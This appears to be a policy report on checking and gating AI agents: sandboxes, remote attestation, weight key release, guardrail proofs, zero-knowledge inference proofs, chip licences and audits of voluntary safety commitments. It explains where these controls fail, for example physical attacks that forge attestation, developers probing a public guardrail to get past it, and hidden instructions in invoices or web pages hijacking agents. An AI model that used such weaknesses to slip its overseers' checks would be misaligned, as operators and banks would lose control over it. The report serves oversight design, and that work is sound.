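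When the agent tries to contact another computer, a proxy checks the request against the policy, based on its destination, its type and the program that sent it. The supervisor adds passwords to approved requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing the password. Operators can change network rules while the agent runs, but changing the limits on files and processes requires a new sandbox.

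If the supervisor can't fetch new settings, it keeps using the last ones that worked. The agent remains confined during an outage, but a permission the operator just withdrew could stay in force until the connection returns. The broker described by He and Yu would reject serious actions in that situation. NVIDIA's choice seems sensible for a programming assistant but would be risky for an agent that makes payments.

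OpenShell's rules mostly concern where a request goes, so they would stop the invoice agent from sending the supplier list to an unknown website. But payments for forged and genuine invoices go from the same program to the same bank address, so the wholesaler would need a broker with its own payment rules to tell them apart. NVIDIA has described OpenShell as an early preview, and its *OpenShell* project page called it alpha software for one developer working in one environment.

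OpenShell's policies set an agent's permissions but don't require evidence that anyone has tested the agent. Other companies are starting to add signed credentials. *DigiCert supports Nvidia Open Agent Safety Platform* (Gibson, 2026) reports that DigiCert, which issues website certificates, offers a signed "passport" that names an agent and its owner, with "visas" that limit what the agent may do and for how long. DigiCert also describes signing agents and models so that operators can confirm what they are deploying before it runs. The passport is an identity certificate, but the same check could require a safety certificate if certifiers issued one.

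### Which gate catches what

The start check is best at stopping agents that nobody has approved, and the action check at stopping harmful acts by approved ones.

| Event | Check at the start | Check at each payment |
|---|---|---|
| An employee starts an untested agent on the cluster | Stops it | Stops payments that break a rule |
| An employee runs the agent on a laptop | Misses it | Stops it, if only the broker has the bank password |
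| Forged invoice with a thief's account number | Misses it | Stops it, if a rule compares the account with the register |
| Invoice for chairs that never arrived | Misses it | Stops it, if the warehouse has to confirm delivery |
| The agent e-mails a supplier's prices to a competitor | Misses it | Misses it, unless e-mails also go through the broker |
| A corrupt buyer approves an inflated price | Misses it | Probably misses it |

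The wholesaler should probably build the payment check first, because almost all the money it could lose has to pass through one bank connection. An agent that advises customers about medicines has no such bottleneck. Any of its sentences could do harm, and few would break a rule that a program could check. Most of the protection has to come from tests before the agent starts, so a check that keeps untested versions from starting is worth more for this agent.

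## Proving which agent is running

A bank that receives a payment order with a valid safety certificate can't tell which program sent it. The wholesaler might have certified a careful agent and then switched to a cheaper model. A signature from the agent's private key doesn't identify the program, because the wholesaler controls the key and can give it to any program.

Within one company, a simple comparison may be enough. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions just before the model runs, and refuses to run it if anything differs. The system doesn't sign the results, because no separate, untrusted party produces them. For the bank, the wholesaler is such a party. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a mathematical proof that some code is safe doesn't assure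 anyone that the live agent is running that code, so even such a proof wouldn't help the bank.

### The attestation protocol

Suppose the wholesaler runs the invoice agent in a TEE. The bank could then check it by remote attestation:

1. When the agent loads, the hardware hashes its code and settings. The result is called a measurement.
2. The agent creates a new pair of keys inside the TEE, and the private key never leaves it.
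3. The bank sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the agent's new public key.
5. The bank follows the signatures back to the chip maker's root key, confirms that the maker hasn't revoked any of them, and checks the nonce.
6. The bank compares the measurement with the one the certifier approved.
7. From then on, the bank accepts only payment orders signed with the private key that matches the public key in the report.

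Without the nonce, the wholesaler could save a good report on Monday and present it all week while running a different agent. Without the new key pair, it could keep the certified agent on one machine to answer the bank's challenges while a different agent sends the payment orders from another machine.

For the sixth step, the certifier also has to work out the measurement the hardware should produce and sign it in an extra field of the certificate. The manifest hash isn't enough because it covers a list of the agent's parts, while the hardware calculates its measurement differently and may include the operating system. The bank doesn't have to see the agent's code, because an auditor can tie its findings to the code's hash, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains.

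The weights are harder to measure because they can fill hundreds of gigabytes, which take time to hash at every start. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs, instead uses a tree of hashes, as Android phones have done for their system files since 2013. The measurement includes only the hash at the top of the tree. Whenever the machine reads a block of the weights, it checks that block against the tree, and the read fails if the block has been altered.

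### Releasing the key to the weights

The bank can now refuse orders from the wrong agent, but the wholesaler can still run that agent. Key release can prevent this if the weights are secret. The model's developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key broker, a service that releases it only to a machine with an acceptable attestation report. An administrator at the wholesaler can switch off admission control but cannot decrypt the weights without the key.

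NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes this process for Kubernetes. The cluster starts the program inside a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. Software inside it collects evidence about the processor, the GPU, the program and its policy, together with a fresh nonce. The broker compares the evidence with values the parties registered in advance. If everything matches, it sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in protected memory. The broker withholds the key if, for example, the evidence is stale, the firmware is unexpected or someone has disabled a security feature.

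NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* warns that changes to the protected software can alter the evidence and therefore the broker's decision. A routine security update could also lead to a refusal and stop the invoice agent at the end of the month, so the wholesaler and the developer should agree beforehand on who approves new measurements and how quickly.

Encrypting the weights achieves nothing if the agent uses an open model, because anyone can download an unencrypted copy. The wholesaler could still protect the bank password in the same way, so that only the attested agent receives it.

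### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is an open format for release conditions. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in TEEs, released a developer preview in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). Later that month, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE executive Imran Siddique, explained how the format works.

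The manifest identifies the weights and contains a policy signed by the model's builder and by the custodian, which runs the key broker. The policy lists the evidence that the hardware must supply and the accepted measurements of the serving software, which loads the model and answers requests. The broker issues a single-use challenge and checks the reply. It then encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only the machine that supplied the evidence can read it. The broker must also be configured in advance to trust a particular manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a lenient policy signed with their own keys.

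Siddique tested the reference software with two requests that differed only in their measurement. The broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for the changed one, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". This shows that the comparison works, but not that the hardware protects the weights, because the test used artificial evidence and a placeholder key and loaded no model. The software also passed 91 checks, which used artificial certificates and skipped the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

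After the key is released, the serving software must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it fails to do so, it must stop answering and erase the key. The builder could therefore stop a faulty model by refusing to renew, as with a short-lived certificate. This depends on the software erasing the key, and Siddique warns that the reference code alone can't establish that. He also warns that approved software may be unsafe. For example, if it has a function that exports the decrypted weights, the attested copy has it too.

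These conditions don't require a safety test. A builder could add one by approving a measurement only after a certifier has tested that version. Even then, the measurement would cover only the serving software. If the wholesaler kept its system prompt and tools in a separate program, it could change them and the broker would still release the key.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) limits attestation to the guardrail so that developers can keep the rest of the agent secret.

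The developer loads a public guardrail into a TEE, inside a wrapper program that controls all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The hardware measures the wrapper and the guardrail. Only then does the developer load the private agent, so the measurement doesn't include it. For each response, the hardware signs the measurement m together with

d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the user's request and r is the response. The user calculates m from the public source code and d from the conversation, and then checks the signature. The developer can change the agent without new tests, because the proof never covered the agent.

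In their experiments, Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with GPT-5.1 as its model. They also ran it as a Telegram bot, which users could ask for a proof in the chat. The two guardrails they tried were Llama Guard 3, a model that flags unsafe requests and responses, and Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims.

| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
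|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the response in the Llama Guard 3 test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Writing the response in the Loki test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed proof took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The TEE has to hold all the guardrail's software in memory, so it needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour. That is 18.5 times the $0.0104 an hour for an ordinary server that could run the same agent, but still only about $140 a month.

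The researchers also simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed proof in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time.

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a proof as proof of safety, for three reasons. First, guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and Loki missed about a fifth of the false claims. Second, a malicious developer can study the public guardrail until they find a way past it. For example, a financial news agent could give misleading advice and still present a valid proof. Third, if the wrapper has a security flaw, the unmeasured agent might run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. Allowing developers to load only a text prompt, and no code, would reduce this risk. Jin and colleagues advise users to demand well-tested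 guardrails, and they expect researchers and users to work out together which ones qualify.

In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-5.1 both ran on outside services, so the hardware could prove that the wrapper sent the text to the right address, but not which model answered there. The paper leaves each user to judge this further gap.

### Replaying outputs without a TEE

If the provider has no TEE, a verifier can use replay checks like Zhou's, which run the model again and compare the answers. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the main replay methods require the verifier to have the weights, the model's full input text and the random seed used to choose its words. A customer who rents a closed model has neither the weights nor any hidden instructions the provider adds. The wholesaler could therefore use these methods for an open model on someone else's server, but not for most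 commercial models.

Replay can take less computing time than the original work. In TOPLOC, one of the methods Song describes, the provider saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. The verifier passes the finished text through the model once, which is faster than generating it again token by token, and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint. The method allows for small differences between GPUs.

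Inspectors could also rerun answers inside a closed facility, so the provider wouldn't have to hand over its weights. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's network, having the provider commit to the records, and rerunning a random sample on machines with no outside connection. If a provider has swapped the model on 300 answers and inspectors rerun 1% of all answers, they have about a 95% chance of checking at least one of the 300. But if a thief needs only one false payment, there is a 99% chance that inspectors won't check it.

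### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights or relying on a TEE. The provider publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the weights, then attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof.

Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that A × B = C for tables with n rows and n columns, a verifier can choose a random list of numbers v and test whether A × (B × v) = C × v. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while the standard way of calculating A × B takes n³, so for n = 4,096 the check needs about 1,400 times fewer. A wrong C is very unlikely to pass if the numbers in v are chosen from a large enough range.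 Proof systems use related random checks, with added cryptography to hide the weights. The provider does most of the extra computation because it has to produce the proof.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype built with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It produces proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU processes about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Preparation takes the provider another 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.

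| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Multiple of ordinary running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 34 s for 1,024 tokens | 341 |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (17 billion active) | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens | 72 to 94 |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 570 s for one reply | 103 |

The zkLLM figures come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which used plain, unoptimised software as its baseline. Anthropic used a fast serving system as its baseline and counted only the time spent reading prompts, so the multiples aren't directly comparable. Even so, progress has been rapid. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

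*Sable* (2026) proves answers from a 32-billion-parameter model 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, partly because it uses a faster GPU. But it doesn't yet hide the weights, so it wouldn't suit a closed model.

The cost is still high for routine use. If the wholesaler spends €200 a month on its model and proving costs 72 times as much, proving every answer would cost €14,400 a month, and proving a random 1% would cost €144. By comparison, a TEE on an H100 reduces throughput by 3% when the chip is busy and by 15% when it handles one request at a time, according to measurements Song cites.

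Infobae reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, which an agent's system prompt and one long invoice could easily exceed. The model version it verifies also calculates with whole numbers and picks words without randomness, while commercial services usually use decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers scored 192 ordinary replies against the whole-number version, and none matched its top choice at every token. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check.

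Song's FlashProve-Next avoids this problem by checking the model's ordinary calculations, within a margin for rounding. It also covers hidden system prompts. To save time, it checks only a random sample of the calculations behind each answer. With the default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still pass. The sampling would still catch a provider that sends whole requests to a cheaper model, but not a thief who changes only an account number. Lowering that share to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song works alone and tested the main version on a very small model, and the mathematical proof that this version hides the weights is incomplete.

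Both systems prove only what the model wrote. If the agent software reads "pay €420" and orders a transfer of €4,200, the proof is still valid. A TEE can also cover the agent software, so it is the more practical choice for the invoice agent if the bank trusts the hardware.

### The limits of TEEs

A measurement covers the software the hardware loaded, so it stays the same when the agent follows hidden instructions in an invoice and pays a thief. It may also stay the same when the agent connects to a new tool while running, so the bank would still need Zhou's check of the tool list at each payment.

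Repeated attestation doesn't fully solve this. According to MITRE's draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, attestation at launch is well established, but continuous attestation of running systems remains largely undefined. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's observed actions by checking whether they fit its authorised job. This could reveal an invoice agent that starts reading personnel files, but a payment to a thief would be harder to catch because making payments is the agent's job.

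The bank also has to trust the companies that make the chips and their firmware, since a flaw in the chips or firmware could let an attacker forge reports. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the company's protected containers also don't cover application vulnerabilities or attacks that make a service unavailable.

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat attestation on widely used processors. This matters most when the operator owns the machine, because the bank wants to check the operator. A dishonest wholesaler with a server in its own office could run any agent and present a genuine-looking report for the certified one. It might also obtain the key to the encrypted weights and copy them, and later revocation would not delete the copy.

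Intel and AMD replied that these protections weren't designed to resist physical attacks. OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem either. According to Help Net Security, a valid signature can't show whether the key behind it is still in the chip or in an attacker's hands.

The bank could reduce the risk by accepting reports only from machines in a large cloud company's data centre, where the wholesaler's staff can't touch the hardware. It would then have to trust the cloud company's guards and technicians, and it would need evidence of where the machine is, because an ordinary attestation report may not include its location. This arrangement is probably good enough for a €5,000 payment, but a machine's owner has a much stronger reason to attack it if it holds model weights worth billions or runs an agent that a government wants to ban.

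## Licences enforced by AI chips

A bank can refuse payment orders from an agent that fails attestation, but the wholesaler's chips will still run that agent. Offline licensing would put the control in the chip itself, which would do a fixed amount of work, then slow down or stop until its owner loaded a new chip licence, a small signed file that unlocks it. A chip licence is separate from a legal licence, although a regulator could issue both.

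### How offline licensing works

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed offline licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the parts it needs, which would work together like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a device number and the licence issuer's public key, and stores both where the owner can't change them.
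2. The issuer, perhaps a regulator, signs a licence that contains the device number, a serial number and an amount of work.
3. The chip checks the signature and both numbers. The owner therefore can't forge a licence, use one licence on two chips or use an old one again.
4. A meter counts the chip's work. It could count arithmetic operations, energy or data sent to memory. Clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip, are another option because they are fairly hard to falsify and roughly track the number of operations.
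5. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows down. In RAND's version it falls to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.
6. The owner obtains the next licence and loads it, and the chip returns to full speed.

The scheme is "offline" because the chip checks the licence itself and doesn't have to contact a server. An owner could carry the licence file on a memory stick to a machine with no internet connection.

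### FlexHEG

A meter limits how much work a chip does but not what kind. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would add a second processor that can apply more detailed rules. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further. It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that would monitor everything going in or out of the chip. The owner would have to install new firmware regularly, for example every three months, or the guarantee processor would block the chip. Either the owner alone or a group of governments could set the device's rules.

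One possible rule would require an unexpired operating licence for certain computations, such as those above a set size. For example, a regulator could license a developer for three months and renew the licence only after auditors had inspected its latest training run. If the developer had skipped its safety tests, the regulator could withhold the next licence, and the chips would stop running large computations when the current licence expired.

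### A budget of 10²¹ operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so it would use up a budget of 10²¹ operations in about 29 days.

A language model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to process one token. A model with 50 billion active parameters therefore uses about 10¹¹ operations per token, and the budget covers about ten billion tokens. If the invoice agent uses 5,000 tokens per invoice, that is enough for two million invoices. A wholesaler with 1,000 invoices a day wouldn't need to renew the licence for more than five years.

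The budget is much tighter for training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10,000 of these budgets. With licences, 10,000 chips could finish that training in a month, but they would need about eight years if the issuer gave them no licences and they ran at 1% of their speed.

The invoice agent could still do its work under the same slowdown. If the limit slowed all operations equally, the chip at 1% of its speed could still produce 40 tokens a second, or about 700 invoices a day. To stop small agents, a regulator would need chips that shut down completely, which would also stop everything else running on them.

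The meter's operation count also doesn't show whether an agent is certified. An agent uses about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, just over a second of the chip's time, whether it pays a genuine supplier or a thief. Deleting the sentence about hidden instructions from the system prompt would not raise the count and might lower it slightly.

Even for large jobs, the number of operations doesn't show what the chips were used for. Ten thousand chips answering customers' questions for a month could perform as many operations as the training run. RAND's report therefore also proposed limiting fast connections to a pre-approved group of chips, because large training runs usually need such connections. Newer training methods need less communication between chips, which makes this limit less effective.

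### Recognising a certified agent

For finer control, the chip would have to recognise the signed workload. A licence could contain the hash of a certified model, and a guarantee processor could hash the weights as they load and block any that don't match. It would also have to block computations it can't identify, or an operator could disguise an uncertified model as ordinary arithmetic. A strict list of approved programs would prevent this, but it would be hard to use for researchers and engineers who write new programs every day.

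Software could instead try to recognise AI work from its pattern of power use, memory traffic and communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Identifying training is also much easier than telling two versions of the same agent apart.

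Recognising the model still wouldn't be enough for the invoice agent, because its tools and payment limit are usually on an ordinary processor, outside the AI chip's enclosure. The licence check would need to work with a TEE that covers the agent software or a broker that controls the payments.

Petrie and colleagues propose "controlled deployment", in which a developer's model would run only on approved FlexHEG devices with its safeguards in place. This resembles the key release described earlier, and neither can restrict open models.

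*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes applying chip licences directly to deployed agents. People affected by an agent would contribute a special currency for or against running it. The system would add the square roots of each side's contributions and square the total, so broad support would count for more than wealth. Five supporters who give 4 units each would score 100, while one opponent who gives 36 units would score 36. If the supporters won by a large enough margin, a signed licence would release computing time, up to a ceiling that depends on safety evaluations. The proposal is entirely theoretical, and it excludes agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.

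### What chips on sale can do

No AI chip on sale appears to enforce a licence of this kind. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026) states that offline licensing doesn't exist on current hardware, and that manufacturers can't add it later to chips that lack certain firmware. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) notes that reviews of the field still describe enforcement mechanisms largely as policy proposals.

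Some of the parts needed for such licences are already on the market. NVIDIA's H100 counts operations and memory accesses, checks the signature on its firmware and can attest to its state. But its counters are meant for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so they would need better protection against a dishonest owner. The closest commercial product is probably Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences that unlock extra processor features. It shows that licence checks can work in ordinary commerce, where a buyer has little reason to spend millions of dollars on breaking them.

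*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-chip metering, off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as needing further research and development. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a technical companion to the FlexHEG overview, aimed for a system that could be deployed by 2027, which looks very optimistic on the longer estimate.

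### Location verification in December 2026

Checking where a chip is requires much less than controlling what it does. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method using the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its own key, and the server measures the delay. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km away. A faster reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but a slower one proves little because networks also cause delays, so the method uses several servers.

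The method fails if the owner can copy the chip's key to another device and leave that device in Malaysia. It is fairly cheap, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers.

NVIDIA first offered location checking as optional software. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it before its release. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA says it covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. The requirement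 is a condition that a private company sets for some of its customers.

A legal requirement to track exported AI chips is now close. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). He has nothing from them in writing, and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed his account. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips.

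Support grew in November amid a scandal over the NVIDIA chief executive's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that both parties' leaders in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The Senate's version already contained the act, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). According to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the act in the final bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

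The act would provide for locating chips but not for switching them off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of a draft, says the text prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and defers throttling until after a feasibility study. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan also included stopping unlicensed chips from starting. He now intends to propose that next year in a separate bill, which would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online. The bill would be the first of these American measures to create a gate, although a licence to operate a chip wouldn't show that anyone had tested the agent running on it.

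### Objections and the designers' replies

Chips already in use are the most immediate problem. A new law wouldn't add meters to them, and many will remain useful for years. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour mechanisms that companies can add through software or firmware updates, though these offer weaker protection. Over time, old chips will become too slow or too few for the largest training runs, unless developers combine them with newer ones. This makes little difference to the invoice agent, which may need only a handful of chips and could run on old ones for as long as they last.

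Tampering is harder to prevent than with an ordinary security chip, because the licence restricts the person who holds the hardware. TEEs have the same weakness. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data. It has an allowance of operations that starts at zero when the power comes on, falls by one with each operation and rises only when the block receives a valid licence. As in remote attestation, a fresh nonce for each renewal stops the owner from reusing an old licence.

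An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Ten thousand blocks would take only about 0.5% of an H100's area. Petrie aims to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so a laboratory that spent months unlocking one chip wouldn't defeat the design. That standard seems reasonable for large training runs but too weak for a dangerous agent that needs only one chip. Petrie has also published only a design, not a chip that others have tried to break.

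CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, suggests starting with chips that are permanently marked by tampering, for use where inspectors can visit occasionally, and working towards tamper-proof chips. Petrie and colleagues propose that the FlexHEG enclosure erase its secret keys, and optionally destroy the chip, if someone tries to open it. They accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

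A remote off switch is also a target for attackers. A thief with the issuer's private key could unlock every chip, and someone who destroyed all copies of the key would eventually disable them all. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping backups of the keys in several places. His chips have no "off" command that a hacker could send, because they stop only when renewals fail to arrive. Licences would last for days so that chips keep working through a network failure, and in an emergency people could deliver new ones by satellite or by hand. Licence length involves the same trade-off as certificate lifetime.

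Foreign buyers may not accept these assurances. China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked NVIDIA whether location checking could give the United States a back door, which NVIDIA denies. Requiring a signed renewal from Washington would give the American government much more power over a chip's owner than a location check does. The FlexHEG designers reply that the hardware should be open to inspection and that a group of countries could control the rules.

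O'Gara and colleagues also argue that if regulators could verify how customers used their chips, they might allow sales to countries that would otherwise face export controls. They concede that governments might need extremely high confidence before lifting existing controls, so the more realistic benefit is avoiding new ones. This gives buyers in countries that expect restrictions some reason to accept licensed chips. Buyers who can already get unrestricted chips have little reason to switch unless every major supplier adopts licensing at about the same time.

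## How far voluntary safety commitments have been kept

Chip licences are still proposals, and most of the other gates described so far are prototypes or products that a company can decline to use. For now, much of the testing before a powerful model reaches customers depends on developers' own promises, especially in the United States. Since 2023, AI companies have promised to test their models, guard them against theft, report what they find and, in some cases, stop work if the danger becomes too great. Several groups of researchers have checked public evidence of whether the companies have kept these promises.

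### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting the models' weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing each model's abilities and limits. The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept them.

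In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the others with their colleagues. A company earned a point only if it had itself published the evidence by 31 December 2024.

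| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53.3% |
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and no company met every indicator.

The paper gives two averages for the protection of model weights, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. They differ because the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which produces the lower average, while the tables give it full marks, which produces the higher one. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published too little to earn any points for protecting their weights.

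The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-made images and sound. But half of the companies made no models that generate images or sound, so they got full marks automatically. Leaving out those automatic marks lowers the overall rate from 53% to 50%.

These scores measure disclosure, so they can understate or overstate how well a company kept its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well without disclosing how, partly because the details would help a thief. A company can also earn a point while doing something that undermines the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies' choices about what to disclose are still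 informative, since all 16 published what their models could do but only five published safety evaluations.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed how companies behave. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign already had business practices that fitted the commitments. Measuring the effect of signing would require scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed.

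### What agent developers publish

The wholesaler needs evidence about the agent itself, because tests of the underlying model don't show how the model behaves once it has tools and permissions. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for this evidence for 30 widely used agents. To qualify, an agent had to act with little supervision, handle general tasks and work without programming, and either the agent or its developer had to be prominent. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields on each agent from public documents, and another researcher reviewed every entry. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections, but only four companies made substantive comments.

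The researchers found no public information for 17% of all the fields. For the fields on safety and evaluation, the share was 56%.

| What the developer had published | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Any results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Evidence of testing by a third party | 3 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |

The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also make the models. Business agents, the category closest to the invoice agent, had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its agents but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Perplexity's Comet, a browser that carries out tasks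 with little chance for the user to intervene. Security researchers had already shown that hidden instructions on a web page could hijack it.

The index records what was public at the end of 2025, and its researchers didn't test any agents, so unpublished evaluations may exist. But a bank that wants to check an agent before accepting its payment orders can't use evaluations it can't see, and it could have read a safety report on only four of the 30 agents. Only one of the 30, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests so that the receiving site could verify where they came from.

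### Two gradings of safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, which are policies that name the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025. Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not.

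*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries. Each framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

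These are low marks on a deliberately high standard. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The graders work for SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's marks.

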